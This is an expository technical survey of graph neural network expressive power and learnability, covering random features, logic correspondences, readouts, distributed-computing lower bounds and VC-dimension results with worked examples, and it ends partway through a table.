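If nodes are given random features, message-passing networks can, with high probability, compute every function on connected graphs of bounded size, according to a theorem by Abboud and colleagues that Kostylev reports. Nerem, Black and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes*, proved that this does not extend to a single network for all graph sizes. Their proof covers the average output over the random features, and networks with a constant $L$ such that changing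 every feature by at most $\delta$ changes the output by at most $L\delta$, however large the graph. ReLU networks that aggregate by mean or maximum and end in a mean readout have such a constant.

For these networks, a few random colours do nearly as well as random real numbers. Rounding a random number between 0 and 1 to one of $m$ equally likely values changes the average output by at most $L/(2m)$ on any graph. Nerem and colleagues then construct pairs of graphs from many copies of the six-node cycle and the two triangles, connected so that colour refinement cannot distinguish the two graphs if it fails to distinguish even one cycle from its triangles. With two colours, the chance that a given cycle and the matching triangles are each a single colour is 1 in 1,024. As the graphs grow and contain more copies, the chance that this happens in none of them shrinks exponentially.

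With $q$ colours, telling apart the two graphs in a pair, each with $n$ nodes, takes a number of trials that grows at least like $\exp(c\,n/q^{10})$ for some constant $c>0$. A fixed number of trials would be enough if the average outputs for the two graphs differed by at least some fixed amount in every pair, so the averages must come arbitrarily close together. No single network can therefore compute a target that is 1 on one graph of each pair and 0 on the other, although for every fixed graph size some network can.

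### One network for graphs of every size

The best-known uniform result compares message-passing networks with logic. First-order logic describes nodes with statements such as "red" and "adjacent to", combined by "and", "or" and "not", and with the quantifiers "for some node" and "for all nodes". Graded modal logic is a part of it that moves only along edges. Its formulas have the form

$$\varphi ::= p\ \mid\ \neg\varphi\ \mid\ \varphi\wedge\varphi\ \mid\ \Diamond^{\ge k}\varphi,$$

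where $p$ is a yes-or-no feature of the node and $\Diamond^{\ge k}\varphi$ means that at least $k$ of its neighbours satisfy $\varphi$. In *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, Barceló and colleagues (2020) proved that a message-passing network can compute a first-order property of nodes, on all graphs, if and only if a graded modal formula defines it.

To turn a formula into weights, take "at least two red neighbours". If red nodes have feature 1 and other nodes 0, sum aggregation gives the number $s$ of red neighbours. The expression $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2)$ is then 1 exactly when there are at least two:

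| Red neighbours $s$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2)$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 998 | 1 |

The function $\sigma(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, sends smaller numbers to 0 and sends larger numbers to 1. Applied to $s-k+1$, it tests for at least $k$ neighbours, and the table shows the case $k=2$, which is $\sigma(s-1)$. It can also compute "not $a$" as $\sigma(1-a)$ and "$a$ and $b$" as $\sigma(a+b-1)$.

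For the formula "blue, with at least two red neighbours", give each node a state with four entries: blue, red, "at least two red neighbours", and the whole formula. The last two start at 0. Every layer computes $\sigma(W_1h_v+W_2\sum_{u\in N(v)}h_u+b)$ with

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\1&0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad b=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\-1\\-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

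A blue node with three red neighbours starts in state $(1,0,0,0)$. The first layer changes this to $(1,0,1,0)$ and the second to $(1,0,1,1)$, so the last entry is correct after two layers. Longer formulas need more entries and more layers, but neither number depends on the graph, and the same weights work for a node with any number of neighbours.

The other direction of the theorem uses the fact that a network with $L$ layers gives the same output to nodes with the same colour after $L$ rounds of colour refinement, so any property it computes depends only on the node's colour. Kostylev, who co-authored the theorem, completes the proof with Otto's result that graded modal logic can define every first-order property that depends only on the final colour.

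No message-passing network computes "lies on a cycle of length five" or "some node in the graph is red" on all graphs, although first-order logic can express both. Networks can also compute some properties that first-order logic cannot express. *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of having twice as many neighbours with one label as with another. If a node has $a$ neighbours with the first label and $b$ with the second, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-2b)+\mathrm{ReLU}(2b-a)$ is 0 exactly when $a=2b$. Networks lose this ability if their aggregation counts repeated states only up to some fixed number. According to *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic* (2025), they can then compute exactly the properties that graded modal logic can express, and this result does not assume that the properties are first-order.

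The uniform setting also changes how the aggregations compare. Sums distinguish more multisets than means or maxima do, but a sum network cannot always replace a mean or max network. Kostylev cites a theorem by Rosenbluth and colleagues that, among ReLU networks with real-valued outputs, each of the three aggregations can compute functions that neither of the others can compute on all graphs. For instance, a mean requires division by the number of neighbours, and no fixed number of additions and ReLUs can divide by arbitrarily large numbers.

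### Adding a global readout

In some networks, each layer also gives every node an aggregate of the states of all nodes in the graph. With this global readout, a network can check whether any node in the graph is red. Barceló and colleagues proved that such networks can compute every property expressible in the logic C², which is first-order logic limited to two variables but extended with quantifiers such as "for at least five nodes". They left open whether C² covers all the first-order properties that these networks can compute.

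*Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2* (Hauke and Wałęga, 2025) proves that these networks can express a first-order property that C² cannot. The property is that a directed graph's edges form a strict linear order, as in a ranking where each node has an edge to every node below it. The usual first-order definition needs three variables because it must say that if there are edges from $x$ to $y$ and from $y$ to $z$, there is also one from $x$ to $z$. Any C² formula can count only up to some fixed number, and there is always a long order that it cannot distinguish from some graph that is not an order.

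A network can test for an order by counting incoming edges. In an order on four nodes, the numbers of incoming edges are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The first layer turns these into 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The second adds up the values that arrive along each node's incoming edges, so the node with three incoming edges receives $1+10+100=111$. The readout checks that all nodes have different numbers of incoming edges, and that a node with $k$ incoming edges has received a number made of $k$ ones. Hauke and Wałęga obtain the same result for undirected graphs by replacing each directed edge with a coloured path.

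*Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout* (Funk and Kojelis, 2026) shows that a GNN can test whether a graph is a strict linear order using only sums and ReLUs. A directed graph with $n$ nodes is a strict linear order exactly when it has $\binom n2$ edges and $\binom n3$ directed walks of two edges. For example, a strict linear order on three nodes and a directed triangle both have three edges, but the order has one such walk and the triangle has three. A sum readout can compute the powers of $n$ in these formulas. Once every node holds $n$, summing over all nodes gives $n^2$. The complete test takes six layers.

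The extra power comes from combining unlimited counting among neighbours with unlimited counting over the whole graph. If all degrees stay below some fixed bound, as in molecules and road networks, Funk and Kojelis find that the first-order properties that networks with a readout compute are again exactly those of graded modal logic with the added statement "at least $k$ nodes in the graph satisfy $\varphi$".

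### Circuits and repeated layers

Circuit complexity gives an upper limit on what a network with a fixed number of layers can compute on graphs of every size. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size whose gates can test whether at least a given number of their inputs are 1. Kostylev reports a theorem by Grohe (2023) that message-passing networks with yes-or-no features and outputs can compute only functions in TC⁰ if they use piecewise linear activations, such as ReLU, and any of the common aggregations. This is roughly because each layer consists of additions and comparisons, which such circuits can do in a constant number of steps, and the number of layers is constant. Grohe also found a logic that exactly matches a very large class of networks in the non-uniform setting.

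Recurrent networks escape this limit by repeating one layer as often as the graph requires. Let red nodes start with $h_v=1$ and all others with 0, and repeat

$$h_v\leftarrow\sigma\Big(h_v+\sum_{u\in N(v)}h_u\Big).$$

Each repetition spreads the value 1 by one more edge, until exactly the nodes with a path to a red node have it. No network with a fixed number of layers can compute this property on all graphs, because the nearest red node may be more edges away than the network has layers.

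Random features make recurrent networks far more powerful. Nerem and colleagues cite a proof by Rosenbluth and colleagues that such a network can simulate, in polynomial time, any polynomial-time graph algorithm on connected graphs. This is compatible with the negative result by Nerem and colleagues, which covers only fixed-depth networks whose sensitivity to the features has a bound independent of graph size.

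### Message passing as distributed computing

Computer scientists studied message passing on graphs as a model of networked computers long before graph neural networks existed. In the LOCAL model, every node is a computer with its own identifier, and all nodes run the same algorithm. In each round, a node receives messages of any length from its neighbours, performs any computation, and sends new messages. *What Graph Neural Networks Cannot Learn* (Loukas, 2019) proved that message-passing networks can carry out exactly the same computations, one layer per round, if their message and update functions can compute anything a computer can.

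After as many rounds as the diameter, every node can hold a description of the entire graph and work out the answer on its own. Loukas concludes that a message-passing network can compute every computable function on connected graphs under four conditions:

- every node has a unique identifier;
- the message and update functions are unrestricted;
- there are at least as many layers as the diameter;
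- the width, meaning the length of the state vectors, is unlimited.

These conditions are strong. The identifiers remove the limit set by colour refinement, and the unrestricted updates can compute the answer once the nodes have received a description of the graph. Loukas excludes readouts from the theorem because an unrestricted readout would make it trivial, since one layer could collect each node's list of neighbours and the readout could compute the answer from those lists. The result is also non-uniform in general, since larger graphs may need more layers and wider states.

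The more informative part of the paper concerns networks with limited depth $d$ and width $w$. Loukas assumes that each number has about $\log n$ bits, enough to store an identifier, so one message carries about $w\log n$ bits. Distributed computing has a model with such a limit on message length, called CONGEST, and any lower bound on its rounds becomes a lower bound on layers. For some constant $c>0$, a network without a readout needs

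| Problem | Lower bound on depth × width | Exponent of $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a cycle of length four | $c\sqrt n/\log n$ | 1/2 |
| Computing the diameter | $c\,n/\log n$ | 1 |

Ignoring logarithmic factors, a graph with 100 times as many nodes needs a product of depth and width 10 times as large for the cycle and 100 times as large for the diameter. Estimating the diameter only to within a factor of 3/2 lowers the exponent of $n$ from 1 to 1/2. Finding a largest set of nodes with no edge between any two of them is harder and takes at least $c\,n^2/\log^2 n$ layers at constant width. Loukas also derives bounds for shortest paths and spanning trees.

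The network is limited mainly by how much information each edge can carry in one layer, rather than by distance. The graphs used to prove the diameter bound have constant diameter themselves, so a constant number of layers would be enough if width were unlimited. The bounds hold even for networks with node identifiers and unrestricted updates, so they also apply to weaker networks. A network with fixed depth and width therefore fails on some large graphs, even if its numerical precision grows with $\log n$.

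The bounds are worst-case results, so some graphs of each size are this hard, but typical ones may be easier. Loukas tested the bound for cycles of length four by training 240 networks with identifiers on graphs of 8 to 44 nodes, drawn from distributions modelled on the hard cases. Even small networks classified every test graph correctly when the graphs had at most 16 nodes, but no network got above 95% accuracy on larger graphs. These results fit the theory but are only weak evidence for it, since, as Loukas acknowledges, a network may also fail because training ended in a poor local minimum.

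### A definition for one network and a distribution of graphs

A 2026 position paper objects to comparing architectures by the pairs of graphs that they distinguish. Vasileiou, Cervino and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Learning Should Move Beyond Restrictive Views of Spectral and Message-Passing GNNs*, argue that such tests allow a different network for each pair, while in practice one network has to handle all the data. They propose to compare two families of functions $\mathcal F_1$ and $\mathcal F_2$ on a distribution $Q$ of graphs with features. The second family can replace the first if, for every $f_1\in\mathcal F_1$ and every $\varepsilon>0$, there is an $f_2\in\mathcal F_2$ with

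$$\operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{G\sim Q}\,|f_1(G)-f_2(G)|\le\varepsilon.$$

The essential supremum is the largest error after discarding inputs of total probability zero. The function $f_2$ may depend on $f_1$ and $\varepsilon$, but not on the graph.

Spectral networks show what the definition adds. A spectral layer multiplies the features by a function of a matrix such as the adjacency matrix $A$. If the function is a polynomial, message passing can do the same, because multiplying by $A$ adds up the neighbours' features. Spectral layers can also use other continuous functions, such as the sine. Vasileiou and colleagues proved that networks with polynomials and networks with arbitrary continuous functions both separate the same pairs of graphs as colour refinement, so the two kinds of network can't be told apart by which pairs they separate.

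In a complete graph, every two nodes are adjacent. If the graph has $n+1$ nodes and every feature is $1/(n+1)$, multiplying by the adjacency matrix $A$ multiplies each feature by $n$, because each node adds up $n$ equal values. A layer that applies the sine function to $A$ multiplies each feature by $\sin n$, so the features sum to $\sin n$. A network with polynomials and ReLUs gives an output that is piecewise polynomial in $n$, with finitely many pieces. For large $n$, this output either grows without limit or stays constant, while $\sin n$ oscillates between −1 and 1, so no such network comes within a small error of $\sin n$ for all $n$. The two families of networks do approximate each other if the eigenvalues of the matrices have a common bound, which rules out arbitrarily large complete graphs.

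Barceló and colleagues had already required one network for all graphs in 2020, so the new element in the 2026 definition is the distribution $Q$. How strict the definition is depends on which graphs have positive probability under $Q$. The requirement is non-uniform approximation if $Q$ contains only graphs up to some size, and uniform approximation if $Q$ gives every graph a positive probability. The size of a positive probability makes no difference. In the example, the complete graph with $n+1$ nodes has probability $2^{-n}$, so the one with 101 nodes would practically never occur in a dataset, but an error on it counts as much as an error on the graph with two nodes, which has probability $1/2$. PAC learning, by contrast, weights errors by their probability.

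## Why being able to represent a function does not mean it will be learned

A theorem may guarantee that some choice of weights computes a target function without guaranteeing that training on enough examples will find those weights. Loukas introduces universality theorems by saying that a universal network can solve any task "given enough data and the right training procedure", but the theorems provide neither the data nor the procedure.

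Let $T$ be the target, $S$ the training set and $A(S)$ the weights that training returns. The theorem and the tempting conclusion are then, respectively,

$$\text{for some }w,\ F_w(G)=T(G)\text{ for all }G\qquad\text{and}\qquad F_{A(S)}(G)=T(G)\text{ for all }G.$$

Neither $S$ nor $A$ occurs in the first statement, so it cannot imply the second on its own. The inference needs three more premises:

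1. The examples rule out the wrong functions.
2. The training procedure reaches a good fit in a feasible time.
3. A good fit on the training graphs carries over to the other graphs on which we want to use the network.

The second premise would be easy to satisfy without the time limit, because trying every setting of the weights would find the best fit. But even 100 weights of 16 bits each have $2^{1600}$ possible settings, a number with 482 digits.

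The first premise partly implies the third. If the target is the only function that fits the examples exactly, a network that fits them exactly is also correct on every other graph. But training usually stops with a small error, and a function that nearly fits the examples can be very wrong on other graphs. The third premise can also hold when the first fails, because training may happen to select the target from the many functions that fit.

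### Two functions that agree on all the training data

Let the target be a node's degree $d$, and let all features be 1. Sum aggregation then gives $m_v=d$, and two ReLU units are enough to compute

$$F_{a,b}(v)=a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(m_v)+b\,\mathrm{ReLU}(m_v-3).$$

With $a=1$ and $b=0$, this is $d$. With $a=1$ and $b=5$, it is $d+5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(d-3)$, which adds 1 for each of a node's first three connections and 6 for each further one. With $a=1$ and $b=-1$, it is the smaller of $d$ and 3.

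| Degree | $b=0$ | $b=5$ | $b=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 3 |

Suppose no node in the training graphs has more than three neighbours. Nodes of degree 1, 2 and 3 give the equations $a=1$, $2a=2$ and $3a=3$. These are equivalent, so $b$ can still be any number, however many examples there are. A better learning procedure does not help, because the degree and the price list produce exactly the same training examples. Whatever the procedure predicts for a node of degree 10, it is off by at least 17.5 for one of the two targets.

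Gradient descent leaves $b$ at its initial value, because the derivative of the squared error with respect to $b$ is $2(F_{a,b}(v)-d)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(d-3)$, and the last factor is 0 at every training node. If $b$ starts at 0.5, training moves $a$ to 1 and reaches zero training error, and the trained model predicts 13.5 for a node of degree 10. A penalty on large weights would push $b$ to 0, which is right if the target is the degree and wrong if it is the price list. The penalty is therefore a guess about the target, and the training examples cannot show whether it is right.

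One node of degree 4 is enough to tell the two functions apart, because its label is 4 for the degree and 9 for the price list. This works only because the architecture is so small. In a wider network, another unit could compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(d-4)$, and the ambiguity would return at degree 5.

The wrong function can still meet the PAC criterion here. If one node in 10,000 has more than three neighbours, a sample of 1,000 nodes has about a 90% chance of containing no such node. In that case, the function with $b=5$ fits the sample perfectly and errs on only 0.01% of all nodes, well within a limit of $\varepsilon=0.001$. But it is wrong at every node with more than three neighbours, and in a social network or a power grid those may be the nodes we care about most.

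Jegelka (2022), in *Theory of Graph Neural Networks*, reports a general version of the example, proved by Yehudai and colleagues. Suppose that every graph in a finite test set contains a node whose colour after $t$ rounds of colour refinement never occurs in a finite set of training graphs. If a network with $t$ layers computes the target, then another network with at most $t+3$ layers has zero error on the training graphs and an arbitrarily large error on every test graph. In our example, $t=1$ and a node's colour after one round is its degree.

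This too is an existence theorem, so it proves that a bad network fits the data but not that training will find it. In practice training may favour simpler functions, but only with suitable data. In experiments Jegelka describes on predicting a graph's largest degree, even an architecture well suited to the task needed varied enough training graphs to identify the right function.

### What cannot be represented cannot be learned

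Being unable to represent a function does mean that a network cannot learn it exactly, because training only chooses the network's weights and no choice of weights computes the function. In Loukas's summary of results, the heading for the negative results includes learning, describing what networks "cannot compute (and thus learn)", while the heading for the positive results refers only to what they "can compute".

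Proving that a network cannot represent a function can save wasted effort. For example, a message-passing network without extra features cannot learn to tell a six-node cycle from two separate triangles, even from a million labelled copies. Loukas concludes from lower bounds on depth and width that if networks of a given depth provably cannot solve a problem, experiments should start with deeper ones.

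An impossibility result matters less in practice when the difficult inputs are rare. If the cycle and the triangles together make up one graph in a thousand, a network that errs only on them is still 99.9% accurate. Loukas claims only that a network below the worst-case bounds will fail on a sufficiently diverse test set. Each result also applies only to a particular architecture and its input features, so marking a node or adding identifiers may remove the limitation.

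One of Loukas's experiments shows that a possibility result can be a poor guide to what a network will learn. The task was to detect cycles of length four. Networks without node identifiers failed even on the training graphs, as the theory requires. With identifiers that stayed the same across all graphs, a network solved the task exactly. When Loukas assigned the identifiers afresh in each graph, the network did not generalise to the test graphs. The universality theorem covers both cases with identifiers, because it requires only that the identifiers within a graph differ from one another.

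A likely explanation is that fixed identifiers let a network learn rules about particular nodes, such as "nodes 3 and 7 share two neighbours", which become useless when the nodes are renumbered. The experiment does not prove that suitable weights existed for the reassigned identifiers, because the theorem allows unlimited width and unrestricted update functions, and the trained networks had neither.

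### How researchers have described the gap

Loukas pointed out in 2020 that universality does not guarantee that a network will solve a task when we train it with a particular procedure, such as stochastic gradient descent. Jegelka's 2022 survey treats representation, generalisation and performance on graphs of a different kind from the training graphs as three separate questions. It notes that many architectures can represent tasks such as finding shortest paths, but some learn them better than others. Message-passing networks do comparatively well, which Jegelka explains by the fact that each layer has the same form as one step of a standard shortest-path algorithm, so training only has to find a simple update rule.

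By 2024 the gap had become the subject of a position paper. *Future Directions in the Theory of Graph Machine Learning*, whose ten authors include Jegelka, calls for a "balanced theory" that studies expressive power, generalisation and optimisation together. It lists several observations that expressive power alone does not explain:

- Several architectures separate exactly the same graphs as colour refinement, but they perform differently in practice, and which one does best varies from task to task.
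- In some experiments, networks with random weights do as well as trained ones or better.
- On tasks that depend only on the nodes' own features, graph neural networks perform worse than they could, although they are able to ignore the edges.
- More expressive architectures often generalise better, whereas classical learning theory suggests that they should generalise worse.

The third observation is the clearest example of a function that a network can represent but does not learn. A network ignores the graph if the weights on the neighbours' states are 0, yet training arrives at weights that perform worse than this.

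The last observation suggests that more expressive power is not always a drawback. The position paper suggests that the cause may be a match between certain architectures and the data, and calls for precise conditions under which more expressive power improves predictions. It also proposes two kinds of theorem about training. One would show that some training method succeeds on toy problems that only deep networks can solve. The other would identify settings in which the best weights are provably much better than average ones.

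Two papers from 2026 state the missing premises as explicit conditions. In *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) note that results on distinguishing graphs do not explain how to choose, from all the functions an architecture defines, one that approximates a given algorithm. Their theorem assumes that the architecture can approximate the target. It also requires a training set with an example close to every possible input, and a loss that penalises networks whose output could change faster than the known limit for the target. If training then makes the loss small enough, the network is close to the target on every input.

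The degree example shows why both additions matter. The degree changes by 1 per additional neighbour, so a limit of 1 rules out the price list, which rises by 6. The limit does not rule out $b=-1$, where the output stays at 3 from degree 3 onwards, so we also need examples with higher degrees. The theorem also requires the weights that approximate the target to respect the limit, which ordinary approximation does not.

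Wittig and colleagues assume the second premise, that training reaches a small loss. In *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*, Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026) object that earlier guarantees of the same form do not show that standard gradient-based training gets the loss low enough. They also contrast their work with Loukas's equivalence between message-passing networks and the LOCAL model, which covers only what networks can express with suitable weights. Their own theorem covers training for LOCAL algorithms with bounded memory, message length and node degree, but it requires infinitely wide networks and training data that consist of the algorithm's individual instructions.

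### What practitioners mean by expressive power

Some of the confusion comes from the term "expressive power", which researchers use in more than one sense. *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Measurement Modeling* (Subramonian, Williams and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 18 people who work on graph machine learning, 14 of whom had experience proving results about expressive power. In response to an open question, 13 described it as the ability to tell non-isomorphic graphs apart, and six as the ability to approximate any function on graphs.

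The agreement weakened when the respondents chose from a list of statements. Ten said that expressive power includes giving similar outputs to similar graphs, and eight did not. They also disagreed about whether expressive power depends on the number of layers, the learned weights and the distribution of the data. A comparison with colour refinement or its higher-dimensional versions can't measure how similar two graphs are, because these tests only determine whether the graphs receive different colours. The comparison also leaves out the learned weights. Subramonian and colleagues point out that it is informative about a trained network only if training has found weights that separate graphs as well as the architecture allows.

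Survey respondents gave an average answer of 3.7 when asked whether graph neural networks can ever learn representations that match the colours of the Weisfeiler-Leman test, and 3.2 when asked whether they do so in practice. On this scale, 3 means "sometimes" and 4 means "almost always". On a separate scale from 1 to 6, respondents rated generalisation as a higher priority than expressive power, at 5.0 against 4.2.

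These averages are rough because the sample is small and mostly researchers, and Subramonian and colleagues warn that it may not represent people who apply the networks. Some questions are also hard to interpret. For example, respondents rated the relevance of expressive power to real applications at 3.6 out of 6 on average. A 6 meant that a more expressive network is guaranteed to do better on most applications, but a 1 meant only that it has a low chance of doing better, so it is unclear what a score near the middle means. The survey is better evidence that experts use the term in different ways than it is of how many hold each view.

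Subramonian and colleagues also obtained firmer results on nine common benchmarks. Within three rounds, colour refinement separated all or nearly all of the non-isomorphic graphs, or nodes in the case of citation networks. A table that assigns each group of equally coloured graphs or nodes its most common label was at least 99% accurate on seven of the benchmarks. It reached 88.6% and 63.3% on the other two, which contain isomorphic graphs with different labels, so no permutation-invariant network could do better.

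The near-perfect scores show that expressive power is no obstacle on those seven benchmarks, but they are almost no evidence about learning. The table uses the labels of all the graphs, including those that would be used to test a network. In the two-class Reddit collection, 1,996 of the 2,000 threads are each alone in their group, so the table would be at least 99.9% accurate even if the labels were random. An inability to tell the threads apart therefore does not explain why the Graph Isomorphism Network scored only 92.4% on labels not used to train it.

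### The case for studying expressive power

Loukas argued that universality is essential even if what matters about a learning model is how well it generalises, because an architecture that is not universal cannot learn some functions, no matter how good the optimiser or how rich the dataset. This is correct, but it matters only if the target is one of those functions. On most of the benchmarks Subramonian and colleagues examined, colour refinement already separates enough inputs to fit the labels.

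Expressivity results also help diagnose why a network fails. When Loukas's networks without identifiers failed on their own training graphs, the theory showed that longer training could not help and that the nodes needed more informative features. Without this result, one might have kept adjusting the optimiser.

Expressivity results are needed for positive guarantees too. In the theorem by Wittig and colleagues, for example, no training set would make the conclusion true if the architecture could not approximate the target. More detailed expressivity results would also help. *Future Directions in the Theory of Graph Machine Learning* calls for bounds on the network size that a task requires, since size affects generalisation, and for more uniform results, which could clarify when a network stays accurate on graphs larger than those it trained on.

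Subramonian and colleagues say the theoretical definitions of expressiveness have guided research into poorly understood properties of these networks. They want to complement these definitions with a practical one, which counts a network as expressive for a task if it performs well on a benchmark for that task. This measure takes training into account, but it combines approximation, estimation and optimisation error, which need different remedies.

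How expressive a network should be depends on what we already know about the target function. If we remove the second unit from the network in the degree example, the network becomes $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(m_v)$. A single training node of degree 1 then fixes $a=1$, which makes the network correct for every degree, including those absent from the training data. But if the labels come from the price list, the smaller network cannot learn them, and the larger one can only do so if the training data includes nodes with more than three neighbours.

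## How many examples are needed, and what extra expressive power costs

In the degree example, one extra ReLU unit meant that the training data had to include nodes with more than three neighbours. To say in general how the number of examples needed depends on the architecture, we have to measure the size of an infinite set of functions. For yes-or-no labels, the standard measure is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension.

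A set of functions shatters the graphs $G_1,\dots,G_k$ if, for each of the $2^k$ ways to label them with 0 and 1, some function in the set gives those labels. The set's VC dimension $D$ is the largest number of graphs it can shatter, or infinity if there is no largest number.

A set of functions can distinguish a great many graphs and still need few examples. One such set contains the rule "label 1 if the graph has at least $k$ nodes" for each $k$. For any two graphs of different sizes, some rule in the set gives them different labels. Yet the set's VC dimension is only 1. It shatters any single graph but no pair, because no rule gives label 1 to one graph and 0 to another that is at least as large.

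In the form that Morris and colleagues quote in *WL meet VC*, the classical theorem says that

$$m=O\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(D\ln\frac{D}{\varepsilon}+\ln\frac1\delta\Big)\right)$$

examples are enough for the training error and the expected error to differ by at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. This holds for every function in the set at once and for every distribution of graphs. If $D$ is infinite, no number of examples is enough for every distribution. The theorem does not say whether any function in the set has low training error, or how hard it is to find one.

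### Graphs of limited size

Morris and colleagues proved that, on graphs with at most $n$ nodes and yes-or-no features, the VC dimension of message-passing networks with $L$ layers and unrestricted width equals the largest number of such graphs that $L$ rounds of colour refinement separate from one another.

The dimension cannot exceed $M$, because any $M+1$ graphs include two that colour refinement does not separate, and no network can give those two different labels. To show that the dimension reaches $M$, Morris and colleagues build one wide network that computes the colours of all $M$ graphs and then works as a lookup table, like the construction by Chen and colleagues. The table's entries are the network's last weights, which can be set to any list of labels.

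The graphs on five nodes without features are few enough to check by hand. There are 34 of them. After one round a node's colour is its degree, and the 34 graphs have 31 different lists of degrees. Three pairs share a list, and the second round separates all three:

| Degrees | One graph | The other graph | Difference in the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | path | triangle and a separate edge | whether the nodes of degree 1 are adjacent |
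| 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 | four-node cycle with one node attached | triangle with a two-node tail | the degree of the end node's neighbour |
| 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 | five-node cycle with a chord | two nodes, each joined to the other three | whether the nodes of degree 3 are adjacent |

On these graphs the VC dimension is therefore 31 with one layer and 34 with two or more. Suppose we use at least two layers and know the labels of 33 of the graphs. Some weights fit all 33 labels and give the last graph label 1, while others fit all 33 and give it label 0. We can't infer the last label from the other 33 unless we assume something about the target or about which weights training tends to find.

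Random examples require even more labels, because some graphs turn up repeatedly. If we draw 34 times, with all graphs equally likely, about 12 graphs never appear. If the target is a random labelling, any learner gets about half of those 12 wrong, an error rate of 18%. It takes about 130 draws to bring the expected error below 1%. Colour refinement separates most of the 12 million graphs on ten nodes, so learning a target with no regularity would require millions of labels there.

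The theorem extends to more expressive architectures if we replace colour refinement with the procedure that matches their expressive power. The extra power can raise the VC dimension surprisingly little. On five nodes it doesn't raise it at all, because colour refinement already distinguishes all the graphs. There are 156 graphs on six nodes, and going through the possible colourings shows that colour refinement fails to distinguish only four pairs, one of which is the six-node cycle and the two disjoint triangles. The VC dimension is therefore 152, and an architecture that could distinguish all the graphs would raise it only to 156. Nearly all of the VC dimension comes from the unrestricted width, which allows a network to memorise labels for all the graphs it can distinguish.

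### Graphs of every size

If there is no limit on the size of the graphs, there is no limit on how many graphs colour refinement can separate, so the VC dimension is infinite. Morris and colleagues proved that the VC dimension is infinite even for networks with two layers and width two, as long as the weights can have arbitrarily many digits.

Their proof stores the labels $x_1,x_2,\dots$ in the binary digits of a single weight, with a 1 before each label. For example, the labels 1, 0, 1 give the weight 0.111011. Multiplying it by $4^2=16$ gives 1110.11, and the digit just before the point is the second label, 0. A network can multiply by $4^k$ by summing over $4^k$ neighbours, so the $k$-th graph contains nodes with about $4^k$ neighbours. The digits further to the left must then be removed. They depend on the earlier labels, so the graph contains one tree for each of their $2^{k-1}$ possible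 values. In each tree, the second layer subtracts that tree's value and applies a piecewise linear function, which returns 0 unless the subtracted value matches the actual digits. The sum over all trees is then $x_k$.

The construction needs enormous graphs, the tenth of which already has more than 500 million nodes. The construction also needs precise weights. Morris and colleagues show that with weights of about $b$ bits, the VC dimension of this family is $b$. Limited precision always keeps the VC dimension finite, because shattering $k$ graphs takes at least $2^k$ different functions. In the earlier example, with 100 weights of 16 bits each, the VC dimension is therefore at most 1,600 on graphs of any size.

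A further theorem allows real-valued weights but limits the number of colours. Nodes of the same colour have the same state throughout, so one can merge them and run the network on a smaller graph with weighted edges. What matters is then the number of colours in a graph rather than its number of nodes. For networks with $L$ layers, $P$ weights and a piecewise linear activation with $p$ pieces, on graphs with at most $u$ colours each, Morris and colleagues get

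$$D=O\big(LP\log(puP)\big).$$

A graph whose nodes all have the same degree and feature has one colour, however large it is. The expression also depends only weakly on $u$. For a network with three layers of width 64, which has $P=24{,}833$ weights, and with ReLUs ($p=2$), increasing the number of colours from 10 to 1,000 raises the expression by about 35%. The number of weights matters far more. With 100 colours, the expression is over a million even if we ignore the constant hidden by the $O$, whereas a typical benchmark of molecules has a few thousand graphs.

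### What happens to the gap when networks train

Morris and colleagues compared these results with trained networks on six benchmarks. They trained on 90% of each dataset, tested on the rest, and repeated this five times. The table shows some of their results for five-layer networks, with accuracies in per cent and gaps in percentage points. ENZYMES contains proteins from six classes, while MUTAGENICITY and MCF-7 contain molecules from two.

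| Dataset | Width | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES | 4 | 31.0 | 25.3 | 5.7 |
| ENZYMES | 16 | 76.8 | 41.7 | 35.1 |
| ENZYMES | 1,024 | 99.8 | 54.3 | 45.5 |
| MUTAGENICITY | 4 | 79.7 | 75.8 | 3.9 |
| MUTAGENICITY | 1,024 | 99.9 | 81.7 | 18.2 |
| MCF-7 | 4 | 92.1 | 92.4 | −0.3 |
| MCF-7 | 1,024 | 99.8 | 93.8 | 6.0 |

Wider networks have larger gaps, as expected from a bound that grows with the number of weights, but they also perform better. On ENZYMES, the gap grew eightfold while test accuracy more than doubled. A small gap is of little use if the network cannot fit the training data.

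Morris and colleagues also varied the number of layers while keeping the width at 64. For each number of layers, they counted the distinct colour histograms (the counts of nodes of each colour) in each dataset after the same number of rounds.

| Layers | ENZYMES: histograms | Gap | MUTAGENICITY: histograms | Gap | MCF-7: histograms | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 385 | 7.0 | 2,819 | 1.5 | 11,533 | −0.2 |
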